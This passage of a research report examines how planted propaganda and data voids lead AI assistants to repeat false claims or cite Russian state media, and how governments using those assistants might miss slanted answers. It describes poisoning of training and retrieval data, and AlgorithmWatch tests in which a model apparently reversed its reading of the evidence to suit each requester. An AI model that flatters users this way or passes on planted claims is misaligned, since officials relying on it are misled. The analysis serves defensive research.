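The table gives the main results. Each percentage is a share of all the answers in that test unless the entry says otherwise.

| Audit | Tested | Answers | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 assistants | 450 | 33.6% repeated a false claim; 51.8% repeated it or gave no answer; 12% cited Pravda |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | 10 assistants | – | 24% repeated a false claim or gave no answer |
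| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 assistants | 416 | 5% confirmed a false claim; 8% cited Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 assistants | 300 | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source (11% for neutral questions) |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 5 models | 3,000 | 16.6% endorsed a claim or treated it as legitimate; 30.9% gave no warning about the source |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 2 models | 128 each | Claude: 70% repeated a claim, 20% as true; Mistral: 71% repeated, 34% as true |
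| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 4 assistants | 18,263 | Cited a hostile-state source: 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English, 4.0% of Latvian |

No two rows measure the same thing on the same questions, so the table can't rank the assistants or show a trend. Counts of citations also need to be kept separate from counts of false statements, because a citation isn't always a mistake. An assistant can reasonably cite the Russian defence ministry to report what the ministry says, as the Global Disinformation Index accepts, if the answer names the source and makes clear that no reputable outlet has confirmed the claim.

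Most of the auditors also deliberately looked for failures, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but doesn't show how often people meet them. *Talking points* reports twice as many state citations from malicious questions as from neutral ones on the same subjects. A better estimate of everyday exposure would need a sample of everyday questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a sample, with 2,100 factual questions drawn from daily BBC reporting over two weeks. However, its questions were designed to test whether assistants get current news right, not how they handle propaganda.

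Alyukov and colleagues argue that an ordinary user is unlikely to be misled, because the user must ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the assistant's safeguards must then fail. This argument is persuasive for the general public but less reassuring for governments, because a question about who controls one village is obscure to most people but routine for a defence ministry's analyst. None of the audits tested questions collected from officials, so any estimate of how much higher officials' risk is would be a guess.

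Assistants also change quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that their answers can vary from person to person and month to month, and that researchers usually can't recover past answers. Newer models have replaced those in the 2025 audits, so those results describe products that most people no longer use. Rankings of assistants also differ between tests. Gemini confirmed the most false claims in the test by Alyukov and colleagues, but it cited the fewest Russian state sources in *Talking points*. It also did best of the five assistants in Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a test of only four questions by a Latvian investigative newsroom.

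Two of the auditors have a commercial interest in the problem. NewsGuard sells data and services to AI companies. In *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), a NewsGuard editor promotes FAILSafe, a NewsGuard product that supplies AI developers with debunked claims and lists of propaganda sites. The Global Disinformation Index recommends lists of sites that an assistant should not use, called exclusion lists, and it tested one on Claude. It has licensed such lists to advertising companies, although it is a not-for-profit company that reinvests any surplus.

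Such interests are a reason to check carefully any definition that raises a figure, such as counting a refusal to answer as a failure, though they don't make the figures wrong. The NATO centre's job is to study hostile information campaigns, so it too might be expected to have an interest in higher figures. That makes its finding that the Pravda network hardly mattered more credible.

### Differences by language

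In the Latvian election audit, the language of the answer mattered more than any other factor the researchers report. Assistants were almost nine times as likely to cite a hostile-state source in Russian as in Latvian. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, the rate for Russian answers was 20.9 percent, which suggests that most of the problem is tied to the language. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the additional exposure in Latvia to its Russian-language media, which Russia has long worked to influence.

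The evidence is mixed on whether assistants are more likely to cite propaganda in small languages, where it competes with fewer reliable sources. Sadeghi describes tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which assistants were particularly prone to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic and several Nordic languages. But Latvian, also a small language, had the lowest exposure in the election audit, presumably because local newsrooms cover a Latvian election thoroughly in Latvian. Exposure could be higher on foreign topics, which those newsrooms may cover much less.

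Assistants have difficulty in Russian because the state controls or influences so much of the news written in it, not because the language lacks text. NewsGuard's test of seven languages in January 2025 fits this explanation, since assistants did worst in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, all very large languages. Sadeghi links the result to weak press freedom, less fact-checking and a high volume of state-affiliated content. But the amount of state text can't be the whole explanation, because state media made up only about 1 percent of Russian pages in the open training data that Li and colleagues examined. The share is surely higher among pages about politics, but assistants may also rank state outlets well because those outlets are large, established and free to read.

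Maristany de las Casas found little difference between the five languages in that audit. German and French had the lowest rates, at 9 of 60 answers each, and Spanish and Italian had 12 of 60. All five languages have many large independent news outlets, so the audit could not have detected the gap that appears in Russian. It did show that assistants search across languages, since the Russian sources that came up for questions in Spanish and Italian were mostly in English. When asked in three languages for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an English RT article that an Azerbaijani website had copied. An official who avoids asking questions in Russian will still see some of this material.

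Asking in Russian is a natural way for an analyst to get closer to events in Russia or Ukraine, but assistants cite the most state material when answering questions in Russian. An analyst who knows the region should recognise TASS in a list of sources, but a colleague who gets a translated summary without the links won't see that TASS was a source.

### Grooming, data voids or poor choice of sources?

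Researchers disagree about why this text appears in answers. NewsGuard and EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project against Kremlin disinformation, blame LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blame how assistants choose their sources.

The case that AI systems are being groomed is stronger now than when it rested on the poor design of the Pravda sites. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents about a plan to "create an alternative information ecosystem", which included shaping what AI systems would later "know" about the origins of the war in Ukraine, NATO's role and Western support. In *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), the lead researcher on the Demos audit argues that the Foundation to Battle Injustice set up its pages for machines to find. The models reached its content through 437 links, on sites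 that made one source look like many, and 98 percent of the pages the researchers checked set no limit on how much text AI crawlers could take.

These facts are much better evidence of intent than of success. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so a plan may describe what its writers wanted their superiors to believe. Websites are also open to crawlers unless their owners restrict them, so the foundation is no more open than an ordinary blog, although many established news sites do block AI companies.

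Sadeghi offers a different argument for the grooming view. By May 2025 some assistants had stopped citing Pravda sites, yet they still repeated the same false stories and cited other propaganda sites for them. Once dozens of sites carry a story, she argues, removing one source makes little difference. This is a good argument against relying on a blocklist of Pravda addresses, but it also weakens the case that the Pravda network itself matters much. The network only copies its stories, so an assistant could often have found the same claim without it. Its translations may add something in languages where the original outlets don't publish.

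The best evidence for data voids comes from the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, in which all 34 citations of Pravda came from the ten narrower prompts. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced 96 answers, none of which cited Pravda. Similarly, Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists had covered exhaustively, every assistant except the Chinese DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

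Grooming could succeed without producing Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts. Alyukov and colleagues assume otherwise when they conclude that their results give little support to grooming. They define grooming as getting text into training data, but a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. If the aim is instead to get text retrieved, a competent propagandist would concentrate on topics with little competing text. One would expect the pattern they found from either a deliberate campaign or an accidental gap.

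A propagandist can also create the gap. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. No such instructor existed, so there was no independent reporting about him. The Danish military told NewsGuard that several of its employees share the name but none has anything to do with the story. Several assistants repeated the story as fact. The invented capture of Volnoye works in the same way. If an invented event is specific enough, there will be no competing coverage until someone denies it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial, so the two accounts disagree less than their labels suggest, because a void is a weakness that grooming can exploit.

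The Latvian results are harder to fit with either account. Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where an assistant had plenty of other sources to use. Exposure did not rise as the election approached, and the openly Russian outlets that supplied most of the citations would have been publishing anyway. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the language differences come mainly from how assistants retrieve sources, not from coordinated interference. The similar result in Sweden supports this conclusion, because a campaign aimed at Latvian voters would not have produced it.

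However, their timing test could only detect a campaign that intensified for the election. If a state flooded Russian-language news all year, the results would be consistently high, with no rise around the election. The researchers say that Russia's long-standing influence efforts worsened the exposure in Latvia. Assistants draw on existing text, and the Russian government has spent decades shaping what is published in Russian. Little of that text is likely to have been planted to influence AI systems, since most of it was written for people.

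The two sets of findings also concern different failures. Data voids best explain why assistants repeat false claims, because those failures cluster on invented or obscure events, while the choice of sources best explains why they cite state media on widely covered subjects. A ministry would need to watch for both, since an assistant that gets its facts right about an election may still repeat false claims about an obscure village.

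An experiment could measure the effect of deliberate planting by comparing an assistant's answers with and without a particular network's pages, leaving the rest of the web unchanged. Liu and colleagues showed with harmless made-up content that planting can work, but nobody has run the equivalent test on real propaganda. Outsiders can approximate the comparison by blocking sites, but they can't see how a commercial assistant ranks the pages it could use.

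On 20 October 2026, during the American midterm campaign, a fake video falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for staged videos. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day. By the next morning, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the accusation when users asked about it.

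Breaking news creates a data void for a few hours, when a false story can spread before reporters have checked it. The group certainly meant to deceive people, but the Council's article says it is unclear whether the group was targeting AI systems or just benefited from them. Google's AI Overviews also supported the accusation with links to pages that did not mention it, and neither the data void nor the group's intentions can explain that error.

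## How do governments use these models, and would officials notice a slanted answer?

Ministers and officials use AI assistants to draft, summarise and think through policy, but little is publicly known about what they ask them. Specialists would probably catch many of the false claims in an answer. They are less likely to notice a slant in what it stresses or leaves out, because every sentence can still be accurate. None of the reports discussed here traces a government decision to planted text.

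The evidence about how governments use these models comes from politicians' own remarks, official records and press reports, some of which rely on unnamed officials. Tests of commercial models outside government provide the evidence about slanted answers.

### Which assistants governments use

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies how algorithms affect society, looked at Germany, Switzerland and the UK in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (April 2026). The report's clearest example is Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who told Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unordered ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the reply and tries again, usually four or five times. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said he was astonished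 by what an AI tool offered when he tried it on a pension law, but he did not name the tool. The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT found that Lithuania's ministers use chatbots in much the same way as Wildberger.

The British government built its own assistant, Redbox, which had over 6,000 users sending 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October it was winding Redbox down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice had agreed with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise. Switzerland has been trying out GovGPT, which runs on Meta's Llama. AlgorithmWatch found repeated mentions of GovGPT in the Swiss press but none on official government websites.

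*AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, names three US government AI tools, StateChat at the State Department and NIPRGPT and CamoGPT at the Defense Department. The study dates from an earlier generation of models, and the departments may have replaced these tools since.

*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) reports that diplomats use AI to prepare briefing books, study the people they will negotiate with, draft agreements and test their own arguments. The paper, written by a former diplomat, urges the State Department to do much more of this. The practice isn't limited to rich countries. After a speech at a technology forum in 2023, Kyrgyzstan's prime minister, Akylbek Japarov, admitted that an AI model had written much of it.

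Several reports from 2026 describe heads of government or their staff using chatbots. In October, *Time* reported that Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, when Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official present said Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate his downfall. Trump ordered the capture the following month. Nothing in the report shows that the answer changed his mind, and he was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked.

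Other leaders' known uses are more modest. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published a Gemini answer that supported his side of a political dispute. His office described this as verifying legal facts, not making a government decision (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). In Britain, Downing Street admitted in November that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, but said nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*).

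AlgorithmWatch also discusses a case in which chatbots may have shaped a major policy. When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, outside observers worked out a formula that reproduced the rates. Several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, with warnings that it was extremely simplistic. AlgorithmWatch concedes that it can't prove the link. A person could also have come up with such a simple formula, and nobody has suggested that anyone planted it.

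### What officials ask

Researchers have almost none of the real prompts they need to judge how exposed officials are. New Scientist magazine used a freedom of information request to get seven ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

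AlgorithmWatch made similar requests in Germany. Wildberger's ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister, despite the hours of use he had described to Die Zeit. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. A digital minister's thoughts about digital policy affect what his ministry does, whether or not he counts them as official. Still, a ministry may be separating private from official use in good faith, treating a chatbot as it would a private notebook.

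In the United States, the dispute is about whether such records will survive. In a letter of 28 October, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) asked Trump whether he had really sought Grok's advice and told him that the law required him to keep every prompt that he or his advisers had sent to a chatbot for official work. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), an administration official replied that the White House keeps all the records the law requires. The law's requirements are also disputed. Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026) reports that in April the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. White House staff now have to keep a text message only if it is the sole record of an official decision. If officials treated chatbot prompts the same way, they could delete a conversation that shaped a decision but did not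 record it.

Congress may still get some answers. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, described the letter as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won back the House, which they did a few days later.

Most of the questions made public would hardly interest a foreign propagandist. Kyle asked about domestic policy and podcasts. Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator, has said he asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. The Grok question is an exception, because a government under threat has an obvious reason to publish text about its popularity. These examples are a poor guide to the questions that remain private, because officials have more reason to keep quiet about a question on a foreign crisis than one about podcasts.

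How much planted text can affect an answer depends on the task as well as the subject. It has little chance to affect the minutes of a cabinet meeting, which Kazakhstan's prime minister watched a system draft in 2024, because the system works from what people in the room said. It also has little chance to affect the British Foreign Office's tool for answering emails about lost passports. Wildberger's use is harder to judge. He isn't asking for news, so a planted story about a port or a village would rarely come up. But if planted text had changed which policies a model favours, that could change which two or three extra ideas it offers him, and he would not see the ones it left out.

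### Four set-ups and what each leaves open

Planted text could reach an official in different ways, depending on where the model runs and which documents it can read. The table sorts government use into four set-ups, which can overlap. For example, a ministry could run its own model on a closed network.

| Set-up | Reported examples | Training route | Retrieval route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public assistant with web search | ChatGPT (Kyle), Gemini (Lee), Grok (Trump) | Open | Open to any page that the search finds |
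| Office product with retrieval | Copilot Chat, Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise in UK departments | Open | Open if web search is on, or if planted text is among the files it reads |
| Closed network | Public details too thin to name one | Open | Open only through documents that staff bring in |
| In-house open-weight model | GovGPT in Switzerland | Open, up to the date of the downloaded version | Depends on the documents and search that the government connects |

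Public assistants are the most exposed to planted text. Auditors' findings about assistants repeating false claims or citing state media could all apply to an official who uses the same product, and a false story can reach the assistant's answers within hours. But the official usually gets links and can open them. The reports about Kyle, Lee and Trump don't say whether the assistant searched the web for their questions. If it didn't, planted text could have affected the answers only through the model's training data.

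An AI office assistant typically answers from an organisation's own emails and files, sometimes along with the web, so turning off web search doesn't fully prevent it from retrieving planted text. If an official saves a report by the fake International Burke Institute to a shared folder, the assistant may later retrieve it like any other departmental document, and a blocklist of web addresses would not stop it. A colleague who receives the answer might assume the department had already vetted the institute.

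A closed network keeps out the live web, but an assistant without recent documents is of little use in foreign affairs, so staff have to bring some in. Slunkin imagines a State Department platform in 2028 that assesses a crisis in the South China Sea within minutes by combining classified reports, satellite images, and sentiment analysis in Mandarin and Tagalog. Such a system would have to read a lot of state-coordinated media. It could reasonably use those articles to learn what Beijing is telling its public, but it would have to avoid treating them as evidence of what happened at sea.

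Who chooses the documents a model draws on matters more than whether its network is connected to the internet. In late 2024 Ukrainian officials tested Strategic Headwinds, a CSIS tool that drafts possible ceasefire terms using passages retrieved from hundreds of past peace treaties and from analyses of the war. Old treaties are very hard to plant, but analyses of the war are easier because fake research institutes produce that kind of text.

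The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. A government that runs one controls which documents the model retrieves and when to replace it, but did not choose the pretraining data. GovGPT comes from the same family as the Llama model that recited an RT article for DFRLab, though it wouldn't necessarily present the article's claims as true. The weights stay the same until the government changes them, so text published after the download can't enter them, but any slant they already contain will remain.

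A tool's name doesn't reliably show which models it runs on. British officials built Redbox as a layer of software around models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it included whatever those models had learned in pretraining. Officials who have a secure assistant on their work computer may also use a public one on their phone. AlgorithmWatch cites research by Tangi and colleagues (2025), which found that it is already common for public servants to use AI on their own initiative, often without a record.

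### The question can slant the answer too

An official would need some idea of the unslanted answer to notice that planted text had changed it. That is difficult because models' advice varies a great deal even without planted text, as two sets of tests show.

AlgorithmWatch wrote prompts of the kind it expected officials to use and varied the details. In one, a policy analyst has received emails from two politicians' offices before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. The office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, supports strong rules because it fears that a few companies will dominate the market. The office of Merz, a Christian Democrat, worries that sweeping rules would burden smaller firms. Both offices ask what the evidence most strongly supports, and the prompt requests both replies together. The model described the evidence as favouring strong regulation in its reply to Esken's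 office and caution in its reply to Merz's, both times with "medium confidence".

AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* of the research attributes such reversals to details like a minister's name. But the two emails in this example also express opposite worries, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the name alone may not explain the reversal. A cleaner test would send the same email twice and change only the name. AlgorithmWatch also says that similar changes sometimes had no effect, and that a model sometimes recognised that it was being asked to support a particular view. The tests were small and exploratory, so they show that reversals can happen but not how often.

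The behaviour still matters to officials, because real requests usually contain the kind of context AlgorithmWatch added. Some guides for civil servants advise them to say in the request who the briefing is for. A model that adapts its answers to what the user seems to want is called sycophantic, and a sycophantic answer is hard for its recipient to spot because it agrees with what they already think. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI could hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Grok's answer about Venezuela might be an example, since it was encouraging to a president who was already using force there, but it might also simply have been accurate, and one answer isn't enough to tell which.

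A second AlgorithmWatch test is more directly relevant to planted text. The researchers gave a model an argument for nuclear power and asked it to rate the argument's strength from 0 to 1. The model rated it 0.78 when they attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a leading Swiss university, and 0.58 when they attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The reason given in the model's output was that such a view was highly implausible coming from the foundation.

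This is partly sensible, because a quotation in which an organisation argues against its own position may be fake. But doubts about who wrote an argument aren't a reason to think the argument is bad. A person might even find it stronger, thinking that it must be convincing if it has persuaded an opponent.

The result suggests that a respected name helps a propagandist when an assistant retrieves a document to answer a question. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents containing false claims, the models adopted the claims about equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions or none. False research institutes may therefore help a propagandist more in retrieval than in training. However, AlgorithmWatch published only one such pair of ratings, and the argument was supplied in the prompt rather than found through a live search.

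The CSIS benchmark compares several models on foreign policy more systematically. International relations scholars wrote 400 scenarios, which CSIS turned into more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some widely used models recommended escalation in a crisis much more often than others. All the models recommended escalation more often to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. On questions of international cooperation, they all strongly favored cooperative policies, especially for the United States and Britain.

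CSIS attributes these patterns to the training data. That is plausible, but a benchmark of answers can't show where a pattern came from, and post-training could also contribute. Newer models may lean in other directions. The differences between models matter more here than which way any one model leans. A foreign ministry that switches suppliers could start getting more aggressive advice without any official deciding that it should, and officials can't check advice on whether to escalate against a correct answer, because there isn't one.

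Ordinary variation between models and between prompts could easily hide a small shift caused by planted text. It also makes planting text a less reliable way to influence officials. If a user's own views can reverse a model's assessment of the evidence, a small shift may make no difference to an official whose question already assumes the conclusion.

The House Democrats warn in their letter that chatbots expose the country to "malign influence from unknown and unaccountable third parties", but their main examples are Musk's own changes to Grok. In one, he had it adjusted to avoid "politically correct" answers, and it went on to praise Hitler in July 2025. As with DeepSeek's pro-China answers, the slant came from the developer, not from outsiders planting text.

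### Would colleagues catch it?

The main reason for optimism is that government advice rarely depends on one person and one chatbot. In the invented case of the port of Tarvona, an official who reads that inspectors have closed the grain terminal can call the port, ask the embassy or check whether ships are still loading. An intelligence service may have satellite pictures. These sources don't depend on the web pages the assistant read, so a false story planted on the web will usually contradict at least one of them. Slunkin, who is enthusiastic about AI in diplomacy, concludes that these systems work best when experts validate their output.

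A simple calculation shows how powerful several readers can be. If three people read a note, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the chances that each of them catches the error:

P(error survives) = (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃)

Suppose each of the three readers has a 60 percent chance of catching the false closure. It then gets past all three 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent, of the time. Now suppose the note contains no false statement but calls Tarvona "troubled" and leaves out that its traffic grew, and each reader has only a 10 percent chance of objecting. The slant gets past all three 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a review process that catches most false facts can still miss most slant.

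The formula also assumes that the readers check independently. If two of the three ask the same assistant about their doubts, the second check adds little to the first. AlgorithmWatch raises this problem for a single organisation, where officials who prompt a chatbot in similar ways can mistake its repeated answer for a consensus among themselves.

People may also check an answer less carefully because it came from a machine, a tendency called automation bias. AlgorithmWatch quotes a paper by Medaglia (2025) that describes two forms of it in policy evaluation. In an error of commission, evaluators accept an AI finding over local knowledge that contradicts it. In an error of omission, they fail to notice a problem or look for alternatives because they assume the system is right. The main risk with a slanted briefing is an error of omission. AlgorithmWatch tested only models, so its experiments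 don't show how often officials make either error.

An official who sees only an AI draft may not be able to tell from the quality of the writing that it is slanted. In an early comparison, Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, used ChatGPT to write his talking points for an international meeting. He called these and the ones his department had sent him "qualitatively close enough to be scary". Comparing an AI draft with one that people wrote separately is a good way to find a slant, but it stops being useful once the department drafts its own version with AI.

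### The false report about a Chinese ship

The best-documented test of these checks inside a government came in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an intelligence report had circulated across the military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the material on board.

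The account rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying, and that the command responsible for the region did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Nothing in the coverage suggests that planted text caused the mistake, which looks like an ordinary chatbot error. The incident is still useful evidence because the same people have to catch a model's false claim whether the model invented it or learned it from propaganda.

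Both sides of the argument can cite this incident. People caught the error and no one boarded the ship, but they caught it very late, after the report had passed through a system full of specialists. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Officials also seem to have learned only at the end that a chatbot had helped produce the report. The British government's AI guidance tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs", but AlgorithmWatch points out that this assumes the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. Later readers can't give AI-assisted passages extra attention unless the author has marked them.

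The ship was also an unusually easy case to check. The claim was specific, someone could establish what the cargo was, and a possible clash with China gave officials a strong reason to look again. A paragraph in a weekly briefing about whether a neighbouring government is losing support has none of these advantages. Publicly known errors are also a biased sample, because reporters can only learn of errors that someone has noticed.

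Checking also takes people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, has said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that military targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill such jobs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports his comments alongside its coverage of the strike on an Iranian school, in which the military missed a note identifying the building. The House Democrats' letter cites a Bloomberg investigation that partly blames "overreliance" on AI for the strike, which killed at least 123 children. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. No one has alleged that planted text was involved in this case either.

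Diplomacy could face a similar shortage. Slunkin expects AI to replace many translators within a few years and thinks it could reduce foreign ministries to minimal staff within fifteen to twenty. The time for analysing a crisis has already shrunk from weeks or days to hours and sometimes minutes. If these predictions are right, governments would lose some of the people best able to recognise a Russian state outlet in a list of sources, while relying more on assistants that cite such outlets.

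### How caveats disappear

Even careful readers can drop a qualification when they repeat a claim, with or without AI. Slunkin's paper, which is addressed to the State Department and has a chapter on disinformation, says that 3.6 million Russian propaganda articles "seeped into the outputs" of Western AI systems in 2024. But the American Sunlight Project, one of the two sources cited for the passage, had estimated only how many articles the Pravda network publishes, not how many reached an AI system. An official who relied on the paper would think the problem was much worse than the evidence supports.

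The Venezuelan story changed in a similar way. Time, as quoted by Goddard, wrote that celebrations "broke out in the streets" after the order to seize Maduro, and that Trump thought afterward that Grok was ingenious. Newsroom America's summary places the celebrations in Venezuela, while the House Democrats' letter mentions only Venezuelan exiles in the United States. If only the exiles celebrated, the events did not test Grok's prediction about people in Venezuela. The prediction was also safe, since "many" people are likely to celebrate the fall of almost any unpopular ruler. A leader who trusts an assistant more after one such success may check its next answer less carefully.

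Citations can help officials notice a slanted answer, but they don't always. In an interview about Lee's use of Gemini, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson argued that people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. But Bryson (2026) also warns, in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, that a chatbot's answer may not have come from the source it names. An assistant could repeat a claim it learned from planted text in training and attach a link to a respectable newspaper. An official who opened the link would see the problem if the newspaper didn't support the claim, but would probably accept the citation if it reported the same facts with a different emphasis.

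Because Lee published his answer, opposition politicians could read it and object. Most briefings stay confidential, so only colleagues can object, and they may have read the same answer.

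## How far could one campaign bias the advice of many governments at once?

One campaign could mislead many governments at once if they all ask about the same poorly covered event and their models give them the same false answer. This is unlikely on any one question, but much more likely than if each government's mistakes were independent. The estimate below draws on audits of commercial models and studies of the mistakes that different models share. Nobody has measured what happens inside governments after they receive a false answer, so that part of the estimate is guesswork.

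### The chance for one government

Suppose that an official puts a question to an assistant and the answer goes into a briefing for the cabinet. The cabinet accepts a false claim only if four things happen in turn:

P(accepted) = P(targeted) × P(repeated) × P(no warning) × P(not corrected)

For a campaign to bias the advice a government receives, it must have published a false claim on the subject, the claim must get into the model's answer, the answer must give no warning, and staff must fail to correct it. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

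The Global Disinformation Index's audit of data-void topics covers the second and third steps. Claude and Mistral each repeated the claim in about 70 percent of their answers. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 percent and Mistral in 20 percent. Claude therefore repeated a claim without a warning in 28 percent of all its answers (0.70 × 0.40), and Mistral in 57 percent (0.71 × 0.80). Some of these answers presented the claim as true (about 20 percent of all answers for Claude and 34 percent for Mistral), while others named a source but added no caveat. The audit chose topics where failure was likely, and the sites that carried the claims may have written them for people rather than for AI systems.

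The fourth step is a guess. The false report about a Chinese ship shows that staff can catch an error very late, but one incident isn't enough to estimate a rate. The nearest measurement comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared volunteer forecasters' predictions on 179 questions on the public site Metaculus before and after ChatGPT's launch. The predictions moved in the direction that models favoured, but they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models.

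This is only mildly reassuring. The study had a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the second set of predictions dates from about two months after the launch, when chatbots were still new. The forecasters as a group were also far more accurate than any of the models, and an official reading about an unfamiliar country may not be.

If staff miss one false claim in four, the chance that a false claim gets through on a targeted question is 5 percent (0.20 × 0.25), using the lower figure for Claude. If they miss three in four, the chance is about 25 percent (0.34 × 0.75), using the figure for Mistral.

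It is even harder to guess how often officials ask a targeted question. Redbox, the British government's former assistant, handled 30,000 messages a week. If one message in 1,000 concerned something a campaign had lied about, and each of those had a 5 percent chance of leading to an accepted falsehood, there would be about three accepted falsehoods every two weeks. At one message in 100,000, there would be about one every fifteen months. This example uses only Redbox's message volume, because many of its messages were probably drafting tasks that needed no facts from the web.

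### Twenty cabinets

Suppose twenty cabinets ask the same targeted question, and each has a 5 percent chance of accepting the false claim. The expected number that accept it is 20 × 0.05, or one, whether or not they share a model, though sharing one changes how the errors are distributed.

If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more cabinets accept the claim is:

Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 20, ≈ 0.000000011

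If each of twenty cabinets independently has a 5 percent chance of accepting a planted claim, the chance that at least ten accept it is about one in 90 million. If a single random draw decides for all twenty, they all accept the claim 5 percent of the time. If they share a draw on 30 percent of questions and err independently on the rest, the chance that at least ten accept it is about 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5 percent.

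A shared model gives every cabinet the same answer, but it doesn't make their staffs succeed or fail together, as these common draws assume. If that answer is false and unflagged 20 percent of the time, and each staff checks it independently, the chance of ten or more failures is about 0.3 percent.

| What the cabinets share | No cabinet accepts the claim | Ten or more accept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
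| Nothing | 36% | 1 in 90 million |
| The answer, but not the checks | 80% | 0.3% |
| Everything, on 30% of questions | 54% | 1.5% |
| Everything, on every question | 95% | 5% |

When governments share the AI systems or sources behind their advice, it becomes more likely both that no cabinet accepts a planted claim and that many do. Errors happen less often but affect more governments at once. This may do more harm than the same number of separate errors, because governments that compare notes would find that they agree and could take that as confirmation.

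The drop in risk from 5 percent to 0.3 percent depends on the checks being separate. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems both learn from resources such as Wikipedia, and may reason from the same corrupted source. Staff in different cabinets who check answers on Wikipedia or with a second assistant may miss false answers to the same questions.

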